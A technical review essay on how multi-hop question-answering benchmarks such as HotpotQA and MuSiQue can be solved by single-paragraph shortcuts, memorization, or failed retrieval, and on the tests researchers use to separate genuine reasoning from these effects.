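If weak distractor paragraphs let a model answer from a single paragraph, stronger ones should prevent it. Min and colleagues took the 50 opening paragraphs in Wikipedia that best matched each question's words and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. Fewer than a tenth of the original distractors remained. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, and to 40.73 when the distractors also had to be about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as a person.

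They then trained the model on questions with the new distractor paragraphs, and its score recovered to 60.10, or 58.42 with the matching types. This model could never combine paragraphs, so neither the first fall nor the recovery can reflect a change in multi-hop reasoning. Training probably taught it which cues still worked, perhaps including traits common to paragraphs that had fooled the earlier version.

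Adding more text did not remove the shortcuts either. When Min and colleagues gave the model 500 paragraphs from a search and made sure they included the gold ones, it still scored 53.12. Some of that score comes from guessing on comparison questions, but adding paragraphs can't fix questions with redundant evidence, because a single paragraph still identifies the answer.

### From possible shortcuts to actual ones

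These experiments show that a model can answer many HotpotQA questions from one paragraph, but not that any other model does so. A person who reads both the Lomako and the bonobo paragraphs and connects them has reasoned in two hops, even though a shortcut was available. To find out what a particular model does, researchers have to alter the evidence and see how its answers change.

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019), Jiang and Bansal added documents to HotpotQA questions so that a model relying on word matching would be led to a wrong answer. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The gold answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". Since no distractor paragraph in the original dataset mentions a similar vote, a model can find the answer by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without working out who the father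 is. Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

"Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts" (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) added decoy documents to HotpotQA examples. Each decoy copied the paragraph containing the answer, but changed the answer to something similar ("World's Best Goalkeeper" became "World's Best Defender") and replaced the name that linked it to the other gold paragraph. The decoy matches the wording of the second hop but is about someone else, so the original answer remains correct. When several decoys replaced ordinary distractor paragraphs, the exact-match score of a model that could read across paragraphs fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. Retraining on examples containing decoys raised it to 37.65%.

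This is better evidence of actual shortcut use, because the model had access to all the paragraphs and still followed the misleading one. But the fall measures how often the added documents misled the model, not exactly how often it had relied on a shortcut before. A model might connect the two gold paragraphs correctly in a normal test, then answer wrongly when the test adds several near-copies of one of them.

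### Removing each gold paragraph in turn

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test that adds no misleading text. It defines "disconnected reasoning" as reaching an answer by processing separate parts of the evidence independently and then combining the results. In the paper's example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. A model that reasons this way finds the only paragraph about a country's independence and answers "India" without checking that the year, 1947, is also when the Cold War began.

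For a question with two gold paragraphs, the test works as follows:

1. The model answers the question normally, with all ten paragraphs.
2. The researchers remove one gold paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
3. They put that paragraph back, remove the other one, and again record the answer and confidence.
4. They keep whichever of these two answers had the higher confidence and compare it with the gold answer.

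The model never sees both gold paragraphs together in steps 2 and 3, so it can't connect them. To avoid crediting it with more points than it earned in the normal test, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the two scores for each question. The part of the score it can reach by disconnected reasoning is then

D = (1/N) Σ min(normal F1ᵢ, F1ᵢ of the more confident answer),

where N is the number of questions. Subtracting D from the normal F1 leaves the part they attribute to combining facts.

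They applied this test to XLNet, a 2019 language model that they had trained on HotpotQA. Its normal F1 was 71.9, of which it could get 54.4 by disconnected reasoning, leaving 17.5 for combining facts. An older and much simpler neural network had an F1 of 60.2, with about the same amount left for combining facts, so most of XLNet's improvement was in disconnected reasoning. As a check, they ran the test on a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time, and the test correctly attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning.

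A model can also find both pieces of evidence for an answer separately, without using one to interpret the other. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to do the task with one gold paragraph missing at a time, and the combined results identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7.

The 17.5 points are an estimate of how much XLNet combined facts, and could be too low or too high. They may be too low because a model that can answer from one paragraph might still connect both when it has them. Lucky guesses on comparison questions and answers from memory also count towards D, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises a model that correctly connects a supplied fact with one it already knows. The estimate may be too high because the model might find the right answer in one paragraph but give a wrong one with greater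 confidence when that paragraph is missing. The test would then count the question as one where the model combined facts, even though it didn't need to.

### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

A model that really connects two paragraphs should be able to detect when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues based a second test on this idea, using three versions of each question. Two versions each lack a different gold paragraph. The third keeps both but drops a distractor paragraph, so all three have nine paragraphs and the model can't tell them apart by counting. The model must classify the evidence in each version as sufficient or insufficient. It gets credit for its answer to the complete version only if all three classifications are correct, so a model that always outputs "sufficient" scores zero.

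If the paragraph about the start of the Cold War is missing, a model that treats the facts separately may still find India's independence in 1947, then use a paragraph about a different war, which began in 1950, as the second piece of evidence. Connecting the facts should allow a model to detect that the years don't match.

This lowered the scores that models could get through disconnected reasoning. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to exploit it as fully as possible, the model could reach an F1 of 59.8 on the original questions but only 40.7 on the new test. The version that read one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 on the ordinary answer score to 44.1 on the new test.

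Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. Trivedi and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether one gold paragraph and a random distractor paragraph were enough to answer a question. The workers agreed that the paragraphs were enough for only two of 115 questions. The researchers estimate that undetected cases like these would lower a perfect reader's exact-match score by about six points, a third of the 18-point fall they observed for models.

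The crowdworkers' judgements reflect the same disagreement as the 92% and 27% figures. Min and colleagues thought that 34% of bridge questions needed only one paragraph, regardless of the distractor paragraphs, but the crowdworkers almost never judged one gold paragraph sufficient. Like Yang and colleagues, they probably considered whether the text *established* the answer rather than whether a reader could find it. By that strict standard, a model that names the founder of Kaiser Ventures from one paragraph should still report that the evidence is incomplete. A model that reasonably treats the shipbuilding remark as background would lose all credit for the question.

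Even a high score on the sufficiency test would not prove good reasoning. It would suggest that a model's use of some facts depends on the presence of others, but Trivedi and colleagues state explicitly that the test can't show whether the model combines those facts in a meaningful way. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) investigates in detail another problem, which is how researchers make evidence insufficient.

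Han and colleagues first looked at deletion, where a relevant paragraph is removed, using MuSiQue, a later multi-hop benchmark. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, scored the complete set of paragraphs higher than the incomplete one in about 92% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Deletion makes the whole set look less relevant, so a model can detect the gap without following any chain of facts.

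Replacing a name leaves fewer such traces, but the edited paragraph can still look odd by itself. In the bonobo example, changing "bonobo" to "okapi" in the paragraph about the animal's former name breaks its connection to the reserve, but also makes the paragraph describe an okapi as a great ape. A program that only measured how probable each paragraph was as ordinary text, and never compared paragraphs, correctly ranked 99.7% of 2,214 pairs of original and edited HotpotQA evidence.

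To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues also made versions with the new name in both paragraphs, so the text is edited but the facts still connect. A model that follows the connection should rate these versions as clearly more sufficient than the broken ones, and its ratings should differ much less between the original and connected versions. In a separate set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, editing changed the ratings of five of the six systems trained to judge sufficiency more than breaking the connection did. For Qwen3.8-27B without such training, the difference between the two effects was too close to zero to tell which was larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the connected version has two edited paragraphs and the broken one has only one. But it shows why a nearly perfect sufficiency score is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning unless researchers also test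 how the model responds to harmless edits.

### Large language models and plausible false chains

BERT, XLNet and the models that Jiang and Bansal tested were small by current standards, and researchers trained them on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions. The models could easily learn patterns specific to the benchmark, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model answers. A large language model usually gets a few examples or just an instruction. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, asked whether such models take the same shortcuts.

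Their results differed by test. When one gold paragraph was removed, as in Trivedi and colleagues' test, Llama 2 13B still had an F1 of 44.2, compared with 68.7 on a set of original questions. It could therefore answer many questions without both paragraphs. But Jiang and Bansal's misleading documents no longer lowered scores. With them, Llama 2 13B went from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama 2 70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, stayed at 58.0. The larger models may rely less on matching words, or they may recognise that the documents are garbled. For example, one document describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an Indian information technology company.

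Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote more convincing false evidence. They took HotpotQA questions that a 2021 study had split into two hops, changed a detail in one hop, and had GPT-4 write a pair of paragraphs that answered the altered question. One original question asks who created the 2003 remake of an overhead-view vehicular combat game made by Bally Midway in 1983. The game is *Spy Hunter* and the gold answer is Adam Dawes. The false paragraphs describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", although the question specifies a game by Bally Midway, not Atari.

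The scores below are from tests in which four false paragraphs replaced four of the eight distractor paragraphs. Longformer is an older model that Bhuiya and colleagues trained on HotpotQA for comparison.

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with four false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40.9 | 26.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.7 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 77.0 |
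| Longformer | 85.1 | 50.7 |

GPT-4 held up best, though Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 examples in all because of the cost. With two false paragraphs, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9.

A model that answers "Jonathan Fields" started from the wrong game, but it may well have combined two paragraphs by identifying that game and then finding who remade it. These losses therefore don't show what share of answers came from one-paragraph shortcuts. For the two Llama models and Mixtral, paragraphs that formed a complete false chain reduced performance more than unconnected ones, which suggests that these models follow connections between documents without checking every detail. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected paragraphs.

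It is also unclear how much the false paragraphs would lower a careful person's accuracy. Five people answered 49 of the altered questions, seeing only the relevant lines and a short list of options. Their accuracy averaged 70.6%, and combining their votes raised it to 84.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that people have no trouble with the false evidence, but nobody answered the questions without it, so the study has no baseline to support this conclusion.

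Asking Llama 2 13B each hop as a separate question gave a more direct sign of shortcuts. The model answered 52.1% of the full questions correctly, but in about a fifth of those cases it got at least one hop wrong. For earlier trained models, that share was close to half. Some of these hop answers may have been marked wrong because of their wording, since an answer counted as right only if its F1 was above 0.5. In another 25% of cases, the model answered both hops correctly but failed on the full question, so it had trouble combining facts that it could find individually.

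### Newer models and missing paragraphs

Distractor paragraphs seem to be less of an obstacle for models that reason at length before answering. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested such models on two multi-hop benchmarks, MuSiQue and NeoQA. The models did as well in long contexts full of irrelevant documents as they did with the gold documents alone. This is a clear improvement on the losses in the table above, though the irrelevant documents were not false chains written to mislead. The test also doesn't show whether the models needed all the gold documents, because every context included all of them.

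Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested that by removing the document for the first hop of MuSiQue questions. They also asked their models the first-hop question without any documents, to separate the cases where a model already knew the missing fact. On two-hop questions where it didn't, the results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B depended heavily on how it answered:

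| Qwen 2.5 7B | All documents | First-hop document removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| Written reasoning | 40.3% | 14.8% |
| After training on MuSiQue | 63.9% | 36.2% |

When it answered directly, the model kept four fifths of its accuracy without the first document, so most of its correct answers probably didn't depend on connecting the two. With written reasoning, it did much better with both documents but kept little more than a third of its accuracy without the first. Writing out the steps may have led it to use the first document, or to notice that the document was missing and decline to guess. Training raised the model's accuracy, but the trained model could answer over a third of the questions with half the evidence missing. How well a question tests two-document reasoning can therefore depend on the prompt, even for the same model.

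## How much of a HotpotQA score comes from memory?

A model that remembers a fact doesn't need the paragraph that states it. HotpotQA is especially vulnerable to this because its questions come from Wikipedia, and most of them have been available to download with their answers since 2018.

A model can use memory to answer a multi-hop question in several ways. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that, without any documents, correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" when asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The model may have seen the question and its answer in a copy of a benchmark. It may have learned separately that Orion Pictures distributed *UHF* and that Medavoy co-founded Orion, and joined the two facts. Or its training text may have linked Medavoy to the film directly, so that it recalled the answer without going through Orion. Only joining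 the two facts involves the inference the question calls for.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Researchers who have a model's training text can search it for test questions, as Gevers and colleagues did for WinoGrande. *HRM-Text* (2026) checked two small language models for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that benchmark questions shared with the training text, then compared scores on questions with more and less overlap. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the larger model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 questions with essentially no overlap, so copied questions can't explain most of its success.

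Leaked questions can raise scores. In *Gaperon* (2025), developers deliberately trained some models on benchmark test sets late in training, and the scores rose substantially. Some larger models also did well on test items taken from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and the developers couldn't tell whether this came from leaked text or from greater ability. They recommend drawing training and test material from different sources. That is hardly possible for HotpotQA, because its questions are based on Wikipedia, which almost every large model trains on.

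Outsiders can't search the training text of most commercial models. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there is little firm evidence of contamination in these models, and its indirect tests found largely no sign of it on CommonsenseQA. This is only mildly reassuring about HotpotQA, whose development questions and answers have been online for eight years. A model that never saw those questions may still have learned the facts they ask about, and it is easier to test whether it has.

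### Asking without documents

In a closed-book test, a model answers questions without being given any documents. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran one in *From Crawled to Published* while evaluating a web-search system they had designed. They tested GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA's development set, half bridge and half comparison.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
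|---|---|
| No text, and an instruction not to use its own knowledge | 0% |
| No text, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 67% |
| Passages found by the search system, and an instruction not to use its own knowledge | 86% |

The 86% is the accuracy of the complete system, which finds passages and has GPT-5 mini answer from them. The two closed-book scores come from the same model and the same questions, so the difference in prompts explains why memory appeared to contribute nothing in one case and two thirds of the answers in the other. A closed-book score of zero is therefore evidence that a model lacks the answers only if the prompt invited it to answer from memory.

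Chen and colleagues call the 67% a ceiling and say they instructed the model to always guess. But their published prompt allows the reply "I don't know", so the model may have given that reply in place of answers it had only partly memorized, and the true ceiling could be higher.

Lucky guesses probably explain little of the 67%, because GPT-5 mini seems to have declined to answer when it didn't know. Given the same prompt with 50 questions about company accounts, it got only 6% right. Most of those questions asked which of several named companies had the highest or lowest figure, so picking a company at random each time would have scored higher.

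Comparison questions make up half of the sample but only about a fifth of HotpotQA's development set. If the model got at least half of the comparison questions right, its closed-book accuracy on the development set's mix of questions would be between 47% and 77%, before allowing for a sampling error of about nine points either way. The low figure applies if the model got all of the comparison questions and 34% of the bridge questions right, and the high figure applies if it got 50% of the comparison questions and 84% of the bridge questions right.

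A model that can answer a question from memory may still read the answer when it has the passages, so the 19-point gap between 67 without documents and 86 with them doesn't measure how much the documents contributed. If the model got 67 and 86 right out of the same 100 questions, it answered between 53 and 67 of them correctly both times. For those questions, we can't tell from the scores whether the model read the answer or remembered it when it had the passages.

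The instruction to ignore memory also stopped working reliably once the model had retrieved text to read. Chen and colleagues examined 34 questions that the model had answered correctly although the search had missed some of the required evidence. In 26 cases the answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, where a one-document shortcut could have found it. In the other eight it appeared nowhere, which suggests that the model used its memory. For example, when asked which prize a British singer's debut album had won, the model correctly answered "Mercury Prize" although the search had found none of the four required pieces of evidence.

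### Making the remembered answer wrong

A more drastic control is to change the facts so that the remembered answer no longer earns any credit. Yun and colleagues did this with MuSiQue, whose questions come with an intermediate answer for each hop. They had a language model carry out most of the work:

1. It turned each question's hops into a chain of linked facts.
2. It replaced the answer to every hop with an invented name, but kept the question and the relations between the facts.
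3. It rewrote the gold paragraphs to match. The invented name at the end of the chain became the new gold answer.
4. It added false trails. A question with three hops got three of them, each leaving the correct chain at a different hop, with a short paragraph for every new fact.

Treated this way, the *UHF* question would come with paragraphs in which an invented studio distributes the film and an invented person founds the studio. The prompt told models to answer only from the supplied text. Yun and colleagues tested two models at each stage, scoring them by exact match:

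| Text supplied | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Invented facts and false trails | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yun and colleagues graded the answers in the last row against the invented names, so even a model that remembered every real answer would have scored zero. The zeros show that models can't guess the new answers, but not how many of the original questions they could answer from memory. Measuring that would take a closed-book test with the original answers.

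The effect of the false trails is also uncertain. The paper's main results list Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the full benchmark as 44.27, not 47.74, with no explanation for the difference, although Qwen's score is the same in both places. The false trails lower Gemini's score by either 3.1 or 6.6 points, depending on which figure is right. It is also unclear what the baseline included. Yun and colleagues describe it as using only the gold paragraphs, but both models' baseline scores are identical to their scores on ordinary MuSiQue, which normally includes distractor paragraphs. If the baseline included them, the models had less irrelevant text to deal with in the invented version, and the comparison understates how much the invented facts lower their scores.

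Gemini lost 8.2 points when the paragraphs contained invented facts. Yun and colleagues conclude that strong scores on ordinary benchmarks hide a weakness in multi-hop reasoning, and the loss could mean that Gemini had been using memory wherever it failed to connect the paragraphs. But the model that rewrote the paragraphs may also have made mistakes. And because each question still starts from a real film, person or place, the new text contradicts what Gemini learned in training. A model that rejects a false statement about *UHF* has failed to follow the prompt, which is different from combining facts incorrectly. Yun and colleagues attribute the loss to "the difficulty of overriding memorized factual knowledge".

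The wrong answers could help separate these explanations, but Yun and colleagues report only overall scores. A model that names the film's real distributor or its real founder has relied on memory, while one that ends up on a false trail has failed to follow the text correctly.

Renaming the starting point as well would remove the contradiction. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gave invented names to everything in chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database about the people, places and works that Wikipedia covers. Models had to answer without written reasoning, with 16 decoy chains mixed in. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of the three-hop ones.

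Unfamiliar names therefore don't stop a good model from connecting two or three facts. Detkov and colleagues tested different models and supplied the facts as a list, which is easier to use than paragraphs. Even so, their result makes it less likely that Gemini lost points on CRiT-QA because it couldn't connect two facts, and more likely that it relied on memory over the new facts or had trouble with the rewritten text. Familiar names did help with longer chains: at six hops, the three models scored 36–71% with real names and 4–29% with invented ones.

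### Joining remembered facts

A correct closed-book answer may still be the product of reasoning. A model that remembers which company distributed *UHF* and who founded that company, and combines the two facts, has reasoned from what it remembers. GPT-5 mini may have reached some of its 67 right answers this way, so a researcher who discarded all of them could lose evidence of reasoning.

This reply depends on whether models really join remembered facts. Researchers call doing so without writing any steps latent multi-hop reasoning. They usually test for it by requiring an immediate answer to a multi-hop question and checking separately that the model knows each fact. The questions must also be ones the model can't answer without joining the facts. Detkov and colleagues dropped any chain of facts in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring items, or in which an item's name contained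 a later item. The models that connected every pair of facts supplied in the prompt connected only 37–64% of pairs when they had to recall the facts, and at most 12% of chains with four or more facts. Some of these successes may still be recalled answers, because training text can connect two things that Wikidata doesn't.

Teaching a model invented facts closes that gap, since no earlier text can contain the answer that combines them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Their success with the mixed pairs is good evidence that latent reasoning exists, though a model that learns two facts can't always combine them.

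In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model can learn both facts and still fail to combine them. They trained a small network from scratch on made-up symbols, teaching it every single fact but showing it two-hop examples for only some of them. The network could later answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was among those used in the examples; otherwise it stayed near chance. In both cases, its earlier layers identified the bridge between the two facts, but its later layers had mostly learned to output an answer that was already there, not to look up another fact. When the researchers made the two halves of the network share the same parameters and ran each question through twice, it succeeded on every kind of two-hop question.

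Researchers can also look for the bridge inside an existing model. If the model works hop by hop, the bridge should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model. They used two- to four-hop questions where the model had correctly given the final answer and each separate fact. They copied the model's internal state at a given layer into a new prompt, had the model continue the text, and checked whether the continuation named the bridge or the answer.

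On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable in Llama 3 at about layer 5 on average, and the answer at about layer 10. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer readable at about layer 4 and the first bridge at about layer 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes recalls a tentative answer directly from the wording of a question. This would explain how a model can answer a multi-hop question while failing on one of its hops.

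Most HotpotQA questions have two hops, and for two-hop questions the order fits hop-by-hop reasoning. But a bridge readable in a layer may play no part in producing the answer, and both models, GPT-J and Llama 3, are small. Llama 3, the stronger model, also seemed to rely less on hunches. Disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage in GPT-J than disrupting them at the question's subject, but much less in Llama 3.

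More recent models are considerably better at joining facts from memory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that link unrelated facts through numbers, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Such a connection would hardly ever appear in text, and always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4.

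Gemini's scores depend on adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, they fell to 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. Even with these reservations, Gemini's lead over GPT-4 is large, and models are unlikely to have memorised answers to the questions.

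A model that can join such unlikely pairs of facts can presumably join the more natural ones in HotpotQA, especially if it can write out its steps. In the formula from the start of the report, some closed-book successes then count toward R, the share of items with a sound inference, and others toward g, the success rate on the rest. The closed-book score measures how often a model can answer without the documents, but we can't tell from it how often the model could skip the inference.

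### Searching for what the model already suspects

In HotpotQA's full wiki setting, a model has to search for its evidence, but it may use the search only to confirm an answer it has memorized. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports this behavior in search agents, which are models that issue their own queries and read the results over many rounds. In its tests on BrowseComp, a set of obscure questions designed to require long web searches, the highest-scoring model without tools answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When agents could search a fixed collection of documents, more than half of their queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in the retrieved text.

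Chen and colleagues had tested GPT-5 mini closed-book on a sample of questions from the same collection, and it got none right. They concluded that nobody could guess or recall the answers without retrieval. The larger models' results show that this conclusion holds only for the model, prompt and number of attempts they used.

The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool working. Six models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions within four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign that agents depend on search to confirm their guesses. But an agent that searches and finds no support for its guess has some reason to abandon it, so part of the drop may reflect sensible caution.

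To remove the advantage of memory, annotators wrote 335 new questions that each depended on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. The new questions don't seem inherently harder, because people with web search solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last to sixth and GLM 5.1 falling from fourth to seventh.

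This protection is temporary. A model trained on text from 2026 may have learned the facts behind these questions, so researchers will need new questions to test it.

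## When a multi-hop answer is wrong, did retrieval, reading or reasoning fail?

A model's memory mostly raises its HotpotQA score, while failed searches, overlooked facts and bad conclusions lower it. Each of these errors can cause the others, so it is hard to tell from a wrong answer which came first.

### How one wrong name spoils the next search

In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a MuSiQue question about who married the publisher of The North Star, an abolitionist newspaper. The model had tools that let it search, open passages and decide when to answer. Frederick Douglass published the newspaper, and the gold answer is Helen Pitts Douglass.

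1. The model searched for "The North Star, publisher, married". A top result mentioned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but didn't publish it.
2. It opened a passage about Nell's life, which didn't contain the answer.
3. It searched for "William Cooper Nell, married, wife".
4. It opened another irrelevant passage about a marriage, and never got back to Douglass.

In step 3, the search engine looked for what the model asked for, but the query was wrong because the model had mistaken a contributor for the publisher. A check of only whether the system found the passage about Helen Pitts would record this reasoning error as a retrieval failure. Retrieval also contributed to the wrong answer. If the first search had returned Douglass's biography at the top, the model might have answered correctly, and its readiness to confuse a writer with a publisher would have stayed hidden.

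Retrieval therefore depends partly on reasoning, so the two are not separate inputs to the score. Suppose a search engine finds the right passage 90% of the time when the query is right. A model that correctly identifies the bridge from the first passage 90% of the time will retrieve the second passage for 73% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A model that identifies it 60% of the time will do so for only 49%. Both models use the same search engine, so the 24-point difference comes entirely from reasoning.

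Poor retrieval can also make a model that reasons well score badly. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini scored 34.2% with no documents, 56.8% with five passages from a single search and 78.6% when it could search repeatedly. Better retrieval can also raise the score of a system that doesn't combine facts. Min and colleagues' model, which answers from a single paragraph, rose from 39.12 to 53.12 F1 after they added the gold paragraphs to its search results.

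The gold answer to the North Star question, Helen Pitts, is also disputable. She was Douglass's second wife, and he was married to his first, Anna Murray, while he published the paper. A model that found both facts and answered "Anna Murray" would be marked wrong.

### Passages the model never asked for

When a needed passage is missing, either no query would have found it or the model never issued one that would. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these cases by giving the model a checklist of unanswered sub-questions to clear before answering, while keeping the model, search engine and documents the same. If the model then finds a passage it missed without the checklist, the passage must have been retrievable. With the checklist, the model recorded Douglass as the publisher at the start and found Helen Pitts in two rounds.

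They then sorted the wrong answers on 1,000 MuSiQue questions by cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Needed passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Model gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that better search moves the main difficulty from finding evidence to checking that it is sufficient. However, the total number of errors hardly changed, and part of the shift comes from how they label errors. If the model ticks off a sub-question without having found the needed passage, they count a reasoning error, but without a checklist they usually count the same mistake as a missing passage. If all 138 reasoning errors were of this kind, 372 wrong answers with the checklist would lack a passage, compared with 382 without it. They acknowledge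 that they may undercount premature answers in the version without a checklist.

The individual recoveries still show that some missing passages could be retrieved. On HotpotQA, the checklist raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 79.8%, probably because a model is less likely to lose track of two hops than of four.

### Planting an error at a known hop

Researchers can study how errors spread more directly by causing one. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) took completed runs of a search agent, planted a fault at one hop and had the agent continue from there. In one run, the task was to name the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had identified Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East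 Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the evidence for the second hop. The agent continued for three rounds and then reported that the president's name wasn't in the evidence.

In one experiment, researchers took runs that had ended in a correct answer and emptied the evidence at one hop, replaced it with irrelevant documents, or added a false or outdated claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82–84% of cases on MuSiQue and 96–98% on HotpotQA. Changing one fact inside an otherwise relevant passage did more harm. In tests that pooled two models and both benchmarks, the agents recovered in about 70% of cases when the change was at the first or second hop, and in 27% when it was at the third.

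An agent can recover because the documents are intact and it can search them again. Recovery on HotpotQA may also be near-total because some questions need only one paragraph, or because the agent remembers the missing fact. Either way, a correct HotpotQA answer is weak evidence that every hop succeeded.

The researchers also gave a language model the full record of each failed run, along with the gold answer, and asked it to identify the earliest hop where the agent went wrong. In the MuSiQue runs with missing or misleading evidence, the model picked the right hop in 29 of 100 cases, no better than choosing one of three hops at random. In the East Timor example, it picked the third hop. It did better when the fault was a single changed fact, identifying 84 of 177 correctly (47%), but many of those runs came from two-hop questions, where guessing succeeds more often.

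Pothuru and colleagues did not rerun the agents without a fault, so ordinary variation between runs may have caused some of the failures. Their results are still a reason for caution about any study that sorts wrong answers into retrieval and reasoning failures by reading the record. The record often contains several errors, and an earlier error may have caused the most visible one.

### Answering before reading

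Some agents find the right passage but never open it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studies agents that see a short snippet of each search result and must take a separate step to read the whole passage. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini answered 215 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions without opening any passages, and it got 58.1% of those right, either from the snippets or from memory.

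Roh and Han then blocked the model from answering until it had opened at least one passage. Its accuracy on those 215 questions rose to 73.0%, which accounts for the whole increase on the full set, from 79.6% to 82.8%. The search engine and the model's reasoning setting stayed the same. On MuSiQue, where the model skipped reading much more often, the same rule raised accuracy from 34.2% to 43.6%.

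More reasoning effort also helped GPT-5 mini, which scored 90.8% on HotpotQA at the medium setting without the rule. It read more reliably and made fewer mistakes after reading. But when Roh and Han turned on thinking in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it skipped reading more often, by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue, and gave fewer correct answers on both. A model that stops too early has arguably judged its evidence badly, but its score doesn't measure how well it would have reasoned from the passages it didn't read.

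### Was the fact in the paragraph?

Retrieving the right paragraph helps only if the paragraph supplies the fact the model needs. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) checked this one hop at a time. Its system used GPT-4.1 mini to break MuSiQue questions into sub-questions and retrieve three passages for each. Another instance of GPT-4.1 mini, which didn't see the expected answer, then judged whether the passages collected so far were enough to answer the sub-question.

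| Outcome over 6,401 hops | Share |
|---|---|
| Gold paragraph not retrieved | 30.7% |
| Gold paragraph retrieved, but fact judged missing | 27.3% |
| Gold paragraph retrieved and fact judged present | 42.0% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that even a perfect search engine would leave nearly half of the deficient hops unsolved, but this conclusion depends heavily on how they count. In the table, they count a hop's gold paragraph as found if it is anywhere among the accumulated passages. If they instead require the search to have found the paragraph at that hop, the second group shrinks from 1,749 hops to 598, about 9% of the total.

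The stricter figure looks more credible. It covers 3,275 hops with a retrieved gold paragraph, and the judge found the needed fact in 82% of them. If the looser count includes all of these hops, it adds 1,164 more, and the judge found the fact in only 13 of those. Retrieving a paragraph earlier doesn't change the facts it contains, so most of the added hops probably come from a mismatch in the counting, such as crediting one hop with a paragraph that belongs to another.

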